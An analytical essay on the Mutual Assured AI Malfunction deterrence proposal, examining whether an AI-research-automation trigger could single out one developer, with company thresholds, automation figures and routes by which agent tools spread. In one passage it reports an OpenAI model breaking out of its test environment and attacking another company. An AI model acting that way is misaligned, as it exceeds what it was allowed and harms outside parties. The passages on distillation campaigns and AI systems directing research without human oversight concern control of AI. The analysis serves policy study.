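# When many AI developers and states cross an automation trigger at about the same time

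## The deterrence proposal and the objection that everyone crosses at once

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping any one state from dominating the others through artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rival states threaten to sabotage one another's most dangerous AI projects, and each holds back because it expects the others to follow through. The three are concerned about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every cognitive task. They argue that a state with sole access to it could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

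A threat of sabotage needs a trigger, an event that would prompt the sabotage. In the MAIM proposal, the example is the full automation of AI research. Several companies and state bodies build leading AI models. If all of these developers can buy the tools that automate research, they may reach the trigger within weeks or months of one another. A state that had promised to sabotage the project that reached the trigger would then have four or five projects to sabotage, perhaps including some on its own soil.

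### What a threat needs in order to deter

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique by David Abecassis from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines deterrence as imposing costs on an action to make it less attractive. The party that wants to deter another communicates a line (a "red line" in most of this literature) and the response that will follow if the other side crosses it. The other side has to believe that the response will come. In Abecassis's example, the United States wants to prevent a large-scale Chinese attack on Taiwan. The start of such an attack is the implicit line, and the prospective costs are American military intervention and severe economic measures.

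Attribution is easy in the Taiwan case because officials in Washington would know which country had launched an invasion fleet.

Abecassis lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the line: the unwanted action must be impossible without crossing it, and the deterrer must be able to monitor it and communicate it clearly. For the threat to be credible, the deterrer must have the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened penalty must also outweigh what the other side stands to gain, and the other side must respond to costs and benefits. None of the conditions requires the line to identify a particular offender. That requirement is usually too obvious to state, but the objection is that a line in AI research may not meet it.

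The critique also distinguishes two kinds of deterrence. Deterrence by denial makes the other side expect its action to fail, for example by arming an ally. Deterrence by punishment makes the other side worse off even if the action succeeds, as sanctions do. MAIM is mostly denial, because its responses, which escalate from covert sabotage and cyberattacks to physical strikes on datacenters, target the AI project itself. It becomes punishment only at the top of the ladder, with broader hostilities against assets unrelated to AI. A state therefore needs a particular project to target for denial, but only a government to target for punishment.

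The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side would answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn against taking the comparison too far. Under MAIM, states disrupt a project because they perceive it as an imminent threat, not in retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program a closer analogy. They think such disruption is feasible for now because leading models need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters too large and too hot to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile.

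Preemption requires more of the trigger than retaliation does. A state planning to strike first has to work out its target from activity inside somebody else's datacenters, while a state under nuclear attack can learn from the attack itself whom to strike back at.

### The trigger that MAIM's authors had in mind

Under MAIM's general formula, rivals will answer any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with preventive sabotage. Jason Ross Arnold quotes the formula in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits. The targets are "destabilizing" projects, which MIRI's critique describes as those that could upset the balance of power by creating powerful new capabilities. Abecassis objects that the proposal never precisely defines which projects count as destabilizing. An appendix does name some critical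 capabilities (highly sophisticated cyberattack, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research), and Hendrycks later gave a more concrete example in a post on X: a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, or an "intelligence recursion".

The proposal defines a recursion as "fully autonomous AI research and development" and distinguishes it from today's AI-assisted research, a distinction Hendrycks and Khoja repeat. Research is fully automated when AI systems design the next generation of AI without human direction, and AI-assisted when people still direct the work, even if AI systems do most of it. The proposal therefore still permits a developer's models to write nearly all of its code, as long as its staff choose the experiments and decide what to train next.

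The MAIM paper describes a hypothetical AI system that does world-class AI research at 100 times the human pace, then 10,000 copies of it. Together, the copies would nominally do the work of a million researchers working around the clock. The real acceleration would be smaller, probably much smaller, because experiments need chips and time as well as ideas, and a million researchers would get in one another's way. But the argument doesn't depend on anything close to a millionfold speed-up. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, on the possibility of doing a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month.

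Proponents favor this trigger over others for several reasons. Hendrycks regards a recursion as the most credible path to superintelligence. It might also turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one, which is how proponents answer the objection that the leading states are close together. If AI systems design their successors with minimal human oversight, the result may obey no state, so even a country's allies would have cause to object. Finally, Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months and to be both detectable and open to sabotage. Abecassis doubts this last point. He notes that others find it plausible that a recursion would happen too fast for any response, and he adds that a deterring state that waits for one is reacting as late as it could. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

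The idea of a red line at this point predates MAIM. In 2024 an international group of scientists, including Turing Award winners, proposed a red line against AI systems that can improve themselves or one another without explicit human approval and participation. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes the proposal and notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. MAIM's wording is similarly unclear about how much human involvement counts as direction, and AI companies' own published thresholds draw the line in yet other ways.

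### The objection in five premises

A critic can accept all of this about the danger and still object that the trigger would not show a deterrer whom to act against. In the table below, a crossing is the date a developer first meets the trigger's wording, and the response delay is the time a deterrer needs to detect a crossing, decide and act.

| Premise | Question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. The tools that automate research spread widely, because vendors sell them or rivals copy them. | How do agent tools spread, and does a buyer gain the same power to automate research as the seller? |
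| 2. Leading developers therefore cross within a short time of one another. | How far apart would the crossings be? |
| 3. A deterrer cannot respond before several have crossed. | Is the response delay longer than the time between crossings? |
| 4. A trigger that several have crossed picks out no target. | Whom could a threat address at that point, and would some other trigger still single out a project? |
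| 5. A threat without a target does not deter. | Which responses need no single target? |

All five presuppose that a crossing has a date, so the wording of the trigger comes before any of these questions.

The third premise depends on the dates of the first and second crossings, t₁ and t₂, and on the response delay, D. The deterrer finds a single project past the trigger only if t₂ − t₁ is greater than D. If the crossings are six months apart and the deterrer needs two months to respond, it has four months to threaten one project. If the crossings are three weeks apart, the second project crosses before the deterrer is ready. With more developers, the number of projects the deterrer faces when it is ready to act is the number that crossed before t₁ + D.

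A separate race, easily confused with this one, gets more attention. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the same team at MIRI, say that states must detect and respond to dangerous AI development faster than any country's breakout time, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. Breakout time concerns how soon one project becomes dangerous, whereas the objection concerns how soon a second project joins the first. A deterrer could be fast enough for one and too slow for the other. Suppose a project becomes decisive twelve months after its crossing, a second developer crosses two months after the first, and the deterrer takes four months to respond. The deterrer can act eight months before the first project becomes decisive, but by then there are two projects to stop.

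Barnett and Scher also stress that policy can change these quantities. States could agree to more monitoring, which would speed up detection, or dismantle datacenters and chip plants, which would lengthen breakout times. So the third premise depends partly on what governments do beforehand.

The second premise does not strictly follow from the first, despite its "therefore". Developers could cross close together without buying anything from one another, through parallel research or theft. They could also buy the same tools and still cross far apart if the seller had used a better version in-house for a year. The objection uses the first premise to explain simultaneous crossings, but the second could be true even if the first were false.

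Taken literally, the fourth premise is false. If five developers have crossed a trigger, it picks out five projects. To conclude that it picks out none, the objection needs a further assumption, such as that the deterrer can't sabotage all five or that some of the five are its own. The second is quite likely under MAIM, where the main expected case is the United States and China deterring each other. A government whose own companies have automated their research can hardly call the same step abroad a bid for unilateral dominance.

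The fifth premise also has a timing problem. A threat has to work before anyone crosses the trigger, and at that stage it need not name anybody and can be addressed to whoever crosses first. The objection holds only if each developer, or the government behind it, foresees that it will cross at about the same time as others and discounts the threat accordingly. If the deterrer could disable only one of five projects and chose it at random, each would face a one-in-five chance of sabotage. That may not be enough to deter them, given the stakes described in *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposes MAIM.

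### Where the premises come from

No single author seems to have put forward all five premises. Various critics of MAIM made these points in 2025, mostly to support other conclusions.

MIRI's critique comes closest to the first premise. Abecassis argues that AI capabilities advance broadly, so a developer can get closer to autonomous research without aiming for it. A model built to be the best at programming will probably also gain new abilities in AI development. Developers can therefore move toward the trigger unintentionally in the ordinary course of business, and a trigger broad enough to catch this would also catch ordinary products. Capabilities can also grow after training, through further tuning or the software that lets a model act as an agent, in ways the developer does not fully foresee. Foreign governments find these changes even harder to follow from a distance.

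He also expects the speed-up that the best models give AI researchers to increase smoothly, which invites "salami slicing", in which a state advances by steps so small that no single step justifies a response. Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, make the same complaint in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, which compares MAIM with the nuclear case feature by feature. They argue that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a nuclear launch, so if the United States moves gradually toward superintelligence, it is unclear at what point China should object.

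Gradual progress both supports and complicates the objection, because if no developer crosses on a particular day, it makes little sense to say that they all cross at about the same time. The two points can be reconciled by treating each crossing as a period rather than a date. Suppose a foreign intelligence service can date each crossing only to within three months either way. If two crossings were two months apart, the service could not tell which came first. Imprecise dates thus make the fourth premise easier to satisfy but the second harder to check.

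The best-known estimate of the gap also comes from Wildeford and Delaney, who say the United States led China by only about six months over 2022–2025. They add that theft of model weights (the files that hold a trained model) could help China keep up, and they used these points to question whether superintelligence would let one state dominate. The estimate is limited evidence for the second premise because it measures the gap between two countries before anyone had automated research, and does not show when individual companies would cross a given line. Six months is also not obviously "a short time", since a deterrer with good intelligence and a prepared response might be able to act in less.

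In a 2026 statement, which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has reproduced, staff of the major Western laboratories said that the leading AI companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research". Chief scientists and co-founders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it. This is more recent evidence that developers are close together, since we would expect several rivals to believe this at the same time if the second premise were true. But the statement reports only beliefs, and companies that are all "close" could cross the trigger a month apart or two years apart.

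The main evidence for the third premise comes from Arnold's commentary in AI Frontiers. He counted at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States in August 2025, each somewhat decentralized, with more in allied European countries, and he doubted that either American or Chinese intelligence could watch them all. He adds that progress may come in spurts that end before anyone identifies them. His example is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, which surprised senior policymakers from both the Biden and the Trump administrations. A state that misses such an advance may fail to respond at all, and one that misreads a stockpile of chips meant for a national cloud service may sabotage the wrong thing. Either error delays the response or ruins it. But the case Arnold fears most, a single rival that breaks away unseen, contradicts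 the second premise, because it is close to the opposite of everyone crossing together.

None of these critics examined the market in agent tools. They did not set out to show that developers buy or copy their way to full automation and so arrive together, although general capability growth and stolen weights would both move rivals in that direction.

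## Wording the trigger so that a crossing can be dated

How many developers have crossed the automation trigger depends on its wording. By late summer 2026, AI systems were writing much of the code at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but people still decided what the research was for. All three companies had crossed one version of the trigger, and none claimed to have crossed another. A deterrer could base the trigger on what a model can do, what share of the research AI does, how much faster the research goes, or whether people still direct it.

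### Four things a trigger could measure

A capability trigger is based on what a model could do if someone put it to work. Testers can check this before a developer relies on the model, so it gives the earliest warning. But test results don't always match what happens in practice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering rather than generating and ranking research ideas, and that companies have trouble fitting new tools into their routines. The paper treats capability tests as leading indicators and proposes separate measures of automation in practice, such as how researchers spend their time and how often a company uses AI in high-stakes decisions.

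The choice of test cases can also decide whether a model passes. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how far it has automated its own work, describes one example. Staff collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had taken a detour. They showed several Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. The best model, Mythos Preview, beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20% of the time. If the trigger were "a model picks the next step better than a researcher does", Anthropic would have crossed it on the first set of moments but not on the second.

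A share trigger is based on how much of the work AI does. Developers already collect such figures, but they have to decide whether to count lines of code, finished tasks, hours or money. One measure Chan and colleagues suggest is the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than labor. Each measure could give a different crossing date for the same company.

A speed trigger is closer to what worries MAIM's proponents, since the danger of a recursion lies largely in its pace. The share of the work that AI takes over limits how much research can speed up. Suppose AI takes over a fraction p of the work and does it instantly. The remaining 1 − p takes as long as before, so research goes at most 1/(1 − p) times as fast. AI has to take over half of the work before research can go twice as fast, and four-fifths before it can go five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit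 Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it, with human code review becoming a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. The "work" here includes waiting for experiments to finish, so a company whose AI writes 80% of its code may still be far from a fivefold speed-up.

MAIM's own wording depends on whether people direct the research. To apply it, a deterrer has to know who makes the decisions inside a company and how much a person must decide to count as directing. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two researchers had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, though the result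 did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. This was AI-assisted research if direction means choosing the problem, but research without human direction if it means choosing the experiments.

### The thresholds that developers and researchers have published

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and AI self-improvement is one of its categories. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called this framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

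One of the tests for Critical self-improvement is met if OpenAI produces generational improvements in its models five times as fast as before for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online critique, makes three objections to this speed trigger. First, it comes too late, because about three years' worth of progress would build up before it was met (seven months at five times the old pace, for example, is 35 months of progress). Second, OpenAI certifies the result itself. In its system card for the model GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category without any external evaluators. Third, nobody can measure a "generational improvement" or know how many months "several" is, because OpenAI has defined neither. Two analysts with full access to OpenAI's records could therefore date the crossing months apart.

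According to the same critique, Anthropic's test requires a twofold acceleration rather than a fivefold one. Seven months at that pace would produce 14 months of progress, so a deterrer would learn of the crossing while the developer was less far ahead. Anthropic wrote in June that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor. It did not say there whether its research was already going twice as fast.

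The critique would replace OpenAI's test with a capability trigger, under which developers would halt once an independent body found that a model's time horizon had passed two months. Time horizon, a measure from the research organization METR, is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. This would at least attach a number to the crossing, but METR could say only that Mythos Preview reached "at least" 16 hours, near the upper end of what its current tasks can measure. Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours. If horizons keep doubling every four months or so, as Anthropic reports they have been, a model would get there from 16 hours in about a year and a half, and METR would need much longer tasks to detect the crossing.

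Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets one threshold for speed and another for capability. A model reaches "acceleration level 1" when Google has used it to speed up AI development and progress is substantially faster than the historical rate. The framework gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches "automation level 1" when it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. This test is much clearer, but it depends on Google's own teams and costs. An American official could not apply it to a laboratory in Beijing without knowing how the teams there compare with Google's.

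The framework does not give the status of any model on these two levels. Google publishes its evaluations model by model, and its rating of Gemini 4 Argon should be in that model's card, which is listed in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. Readers might still learn of a crossing late, because Google carries out its critical capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, and its researchers may have been using the model internally for some time by then. Google aims to inform government authorities only when a model at a critical level poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, so a model could cross with its safeguards in place without any foreign government hearing of it.

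The most exact wordings come from outside the companies. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, contains two. A developer is past Threshold One if it would lose more productivity by giving up AI agents in its software research than by laying off half of its engineers and researchers. Threshold Two applies if agents could, within about a year, bring AI to the point where it could kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. They would have to do this with less than 100 times the computing power that leading developers use for training, and with help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. The paper describes both thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action" and allows that nobody may ever cross the second.

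Threshold One is precise enough to test. If agents multiply a developer's output by u, giving them up would reduce that output by a fraction 1 − 1/u. Laying off half of the staff would reduce it by about half. The developer has therefore crossed the threshold once u is greater than 2. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams, and the median respondent estimated that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI models. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and notes METR's finding that developers can overestimate such gains. But the estimate would have to be at least twice the true figure for Anthropic not to have crossed the threshold. Scarce chips complicate this calculation because they would reduce both losses.

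None of these wordings settles who declares a crossing. Developers currently do it themselves, and outsiders may disagree, as they did after an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and attacked another company in July 2026. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that if this did not cross OpenAI's Critical line for cybersecurity, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold works. Another person Fortune interviewed thought the line might require a more severe kind of vulnerability. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in a newer model, Astra. A foreign government could have dated OpenAI's crossing to July or to August, or decided that OpenAI had not crossed yet, since being unable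 to rule out a capability is not the same as finding it. If two rivals are only weeks apart, this uncertainty determines whether the government thinks one or both of them have crossed, and so how many targets it has.

### The same developers under each wording

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. If a workday is eight hours, that is about one agent running day and night for each researcher. Before June, the agents' total hours had been below those of the staff.

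However, an hour of agent time is not equivalent to an hour of research. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind them.

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, which the company says is because they include scripts and experimental code. If a trigger were set at 90% of code, Anthropic would have crossed it by its leaders' count but possibly not by the count of merged code.

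Anthropic's figure for research is much lower. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, under human supervision. That figure was for August, up from under 1% in February, and is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. For Google, Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 figure from its parent company, Alphabet, that AI generates 50% of new code. The share has probably risen since.

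| Wording of the trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model could do the research | Claude matches or beats skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but lags well behind at choosing goals | "Automated research intern" for well-defined tasks of up to a few days | Automation level 1 defined; no status in the framework |
| AI does a stated share of the work | Over 80% of merged code (May 2026); "leads" 26% of research and development (August 2026) | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday (mid-August 2026) | 50% of new code (2026) |
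| Research goes faster by a stated factor | Staff estimate of about 4 times the output per person (March 2026); no factor for AI progress as a whole | More experiments per researcher; no factor for AI progress as a whole | Acceleration level 1 defined; no status in the framework |
| People no longer direct the research | Not met: people choose the problems | Not met: people set priorities and judge results | No status in the framework |

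The companies produced all of these figures themselves, and each defined its own terms. Merged code, new code and hours of agent time have no common unit, so the figures of 80%, 50% and 3.1 don't show which company is ahead. All three companies are American, so their figures don't show the state of research at a Chinese developer, whose crossing Washington would most need to date.

### What the wording does to the objection

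Anthropic and Google would already have crossed a trigger set at AI writing half of a developer's new code. OpenAI very probably would have too, since its researchers use coding agents heavily. A deterrer who adopted this wording today would be threatening several companies at once over the ordinary use of a commercial product. The objection that many developers would cross together fully holds against this trigger. But "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that introduced MAIM, never proposed it, and explicitly permits AI-assisted research. A critic who cites the code figures to show that everyone has crossed is criticizing a much weaker trigger than the paper's.

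No developer is known to have crossed the trigger as MAIM words it. OpenAI reports that people still decide which results to pursue and whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. Anthropic reports a large gap between Claude and people in choosing goals. The 2026 statement signed by staff of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI described the leading companies as possibly "close" to automating AI research, which implies that they had not yet done so. The objection's second premise, that developers cross within a short time of one another, is therefore still a forecast. We can't predict from the share of code that AI writes today whether one developer will cross a year before any other or five will cross within a month.

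A deterrer might also be tempted by wordings between these two, such as a twofold speed-up or AI leading half of all research. Developers might well cross these one at a time, but their order could depend on the accounting. Anthropic's estimate of the share of research that Claude leads rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. It would have crossed both 5% and 25% in that period, so even a fivefold change in the threshold would have moved the date by less than six months. But rivals may be only months apart, so a slightly more generous definition of "leads" could put the second company first.

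Waiting periods cause a different problem, because they exclude developers that have already begun to accelerate. Suppose the wording requires six months of sustained acceleration, and a second developer begins to accelerate two months after the first. When the first developer crosses the trigger, it is the only one that counts as a target under the wording. But the second has by then been accelerating for four months, and would continue if the deterrer stopped only the first.

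The strict wording also has a loophole. A developer could formally avoid full automation by employing a few people to approve whatever its AI systems propose. If every developer did this, none would officially cross, however fast the research went, and the deterrer would again have nobody to threaten.

### Precision and its price

An obvious remedy is to make the wording more concrete, but AI researchers disagree about whether that would help. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but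 the group was split on "red lines", which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments if crossed.

Even supporters of red lines saw problems with them. Participant 24, a forecasting researcher, said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk one is worried about. The proposed line at a two-month time horizon, for example, is a clear number, but a model might pass it on software tasks and still be unable to choose which experiments are worth running. A company might also automate its research with many cheaper models that each fall short of the line. The wording "AI systems design the next generation without human direction" describes the danger directly, which makes it hard to test.

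Other participants doubted that anyone could verify compliance, or worried about timing. Participant 10 thought that a line set too early could hold back beneficial work, while one set too late would be useless when needed. Participant 4, from a leading AI company, suspected that any threshold set now would look silly in hindsight, because developers might reach it and find that little had changed. That would be especially awkward for MAIM, because a deterrer has committed to sabotage when the threshold is reached.

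In the interviews, Participant 8 called a red line "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which supports using simple lines. Deterrence needs this crude reliability more than most regulation does, because the other side has to know in advance what will provoke the response. A deterrer might reasonably accept a line that fits the danger badly if both sides would agree on the date it was crossed.

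The study is better evidence of what the interviewees argued than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, many of them found through personal connections and recommendations, and one author coded the interviews. The interviews also predate all the company figures from 2026. Their evidence on China is mainly one professor's impression that companies there are "very application oriented" and that people regard an intelligence explosion as years away. If he is right, Chinese developers may have less reason to track their own automation, and outsiders would find it even harder to date their crossings.

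Almost all participants favored measures to increase transparency, such as mandatory reporting on how far companies have automated their research. Such reporting involves no threat, but it could tell a deterring state when a developer crossed the trigger. OpenAI also wants a rule requiring it and other companies to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. An American law could impose that on American companies, but Washington would need Beijing's cooperation or its own intelligence services to get comparable figures on Chinese developers.

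## Tracing how agent tools spread the means to automate research

The objection's first premise is that tools for automating research spread widely, because vendors sell them or rivals copy them. This is true of coding agents, AI systems that write, run and correct software with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all sell them. But a developer also needs other things to automate its research, and it cannot buy all of them.

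### What a developer needs

AI research is partly engineering and partly judgment. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which describes a July 2025 workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes the work of research engineers from that of research scientists. Engineers write the code for experiments, keep them running and fix bugs, while scientists come up with hypotheses, interpret surprising results and decide which ideas get computing power. To automate all of this work, a developer needs five things.

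| What the developer needs | Can it buy this? | Can it copy this? |
|---|---|---|
| A capable model | Yes, once a vendor releases one and agrees to serve it | Partly, by training on the model's outputs; fully, by stealing the weights |
| Software that runs many agents | Yes | Yes, from open-source tools and published methods |
| Computing power | Yes, within the limits of supply and export controls | No |
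| In-house code and research data | Rarely, short of buying the company that owns them | Partly, through new staff or theft |
| A decision to remove human direction | No | No |

An agent needs in-house material to improve a training run, because it has to know how that company's training code works and which ideas its staff have already tried. Toner and colleagues found the same need when they considered how to test AI on whole research projects, since a realistic test would probably require training code, datasets and records of past experiments. Companies keep this material private, and public versions may already be in the models' training data. A start-up that subscribes to the best agent on the market may still have no record of past experiments to give it.

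MAIM's trigger depends on a developer's decision to remove human direction, which takes no extra resources and can be made at any time. A company could have everything else in place and still keep its researchers in charge for another year because it doesn't trust the agents. A weaker rival could hand over control early and accept worse results, so developers need not cross the trigger in order of ability.

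### The routes from one developer to another

Buying an agent is the simplest way to get tools for automating research. Clark notes in *Automating AI Research* that one agent can already supervise several others in widely used products such as Claude Code and OpenCode, so a buyer gets the software for running many agents along with access to the model. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of new data scientists who give Claude Code their entire codebase and have it explain how the parts depend on one another. Any customer can do the same, although a rival developer would be showing its code to a competitor.

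A developer can also acquire an agent tool by buying the company that makes it. In June 2026 SpaceX, which had combined with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February, agreed to buy Cursor, the maker of a popular coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX wanted an agent to compete with those built by Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google, and that it had been training a model with Cursor for months.

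Open-weight models are a second route. Their developers publish the weights, and anyone with enough chips can then run and modify the models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, further trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. If a developer automates its research with an open-weight model, no vendor can cut off access or watch what the agents are working on. But the best open-weight models have usually been weaker than the best closed ones.

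The Shanghai researchers trained Qwen on answers from OpenAI's o1, so their project also used distillation, in which a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and targeted agentic coding and tool coordination, the skills a developer would want for automating research. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

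The numbers have since grown, with Anthropic attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, according to ThePrint. These are one company's accusations against its competitors, but Chinese researchers have openly published similar work on a smaller scale. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which reports a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese documents, describes a February 2026 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model to organize such teams.

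Sources disagree about how much ability distillation transfers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. One reason may be that American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from about 5% in early 2024, according to Realtid's *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, a Swedish summary of reporting by The Economist. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error and can gain abilities that are hard to extract from its answers. Developers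 also can't distill a rival's model until it is available to outsiders.

Published methods spread without any such wait. Clark worked mainly from public papers and products when he concluded that AI can automate "vast swatches, perhaps the entirety, of AI engineering", though he was less sure about AI research. One of his examples is PostTrainBench, which tests whether agents can raise the scores of small open-weight models by training them further. As of April 2026, the best agents reached 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions that the models' own developers had tuned. So anyone can attempt a small version of automated AI research with public materials and get about half of the way to expert results. Clark expects this to be harder with the largest models, which cost far more and take many people's work.

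The published methods are attracting investment. Clark reports that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million to automate AI research. Its investors are betting that a newcomer can put together what it needs, though the money also pays for chips and experienced staff.

Experienced staff who change companies bring unpublished knowledge with them, such as a sense of which experiments are a waste of time. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* mentions reports that Meta offered signing bonuses of $100 million to researchers at rival companies. In the same article, Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought says that the top researchers behind the biggest innovations may number only in the "double digits". If so, a competitor could gain much of a company's research judgment by hiring a few of them. However, new hires can't lawfully bring the code or the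 experiment logs, and their knowledge goes out of date.

Stealing a model's weights is the most complete way to copy it, and a thief can steal even a model that its developer has never released. But the thief still needs chips to run the copy, which doesn't improve when the original does. If the victim's agents are producing a better model every few weeks, the copy will soon be obsolete unless the thief can use it to automate their own research.

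### What holds the tools back

The most important barrier is that companies, as Toner and colleagues report, often use new models for their own research before releasing them. Their staff also know the models' strengths and weaknesses better than any customer does. One employee at the workshop described using internal tools to generate around a thousand new training environments for future models, far more than he could have made alone. A customer who later buys a model trained in those environments benefits from them, but by then the seller may be using its successor.

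In 2025 the head start that companies got from their internal models appeared to be short. Most of the people Transformer interviewed believed that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of the public ones. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, said of models that companies supposedly hold back, "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." A company's valuation depends on investors believing that it has a technical edge, which is difficult to show with a secret model.

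Davidson thinks the incentive to sell models could reverse once AI drives most of a company's research. A developer gains more from selling a model that only helps programmers, but it might gain more from keeping one that could do the whole research program, because every rival that bought such a model would get the same advantage. The first premise could therefore be true of every earlier tool but false of the one that completes the automation. Toner and colleagues want companies to disclose how far their internal models are ahead of their public ones, which would also be useful information for a deterrer.

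Restricted releases delay the spread further. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, Fortune (2026) reported, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone in response. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Two weeks later, the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, Fortune (2026) reported. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

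Fable 5 was off the market for 18 days. Axios adds that OpenAI had just released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, at the government's request. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with a limited set of organizations in September 2026 and promising access to paying ChatGPT users within days. Delays this short would barely set one developer behind another. The June order matters more as a precedent, since a government that can pull a model from the market over cybersecurity could also pull one that automates research, and for much longer.

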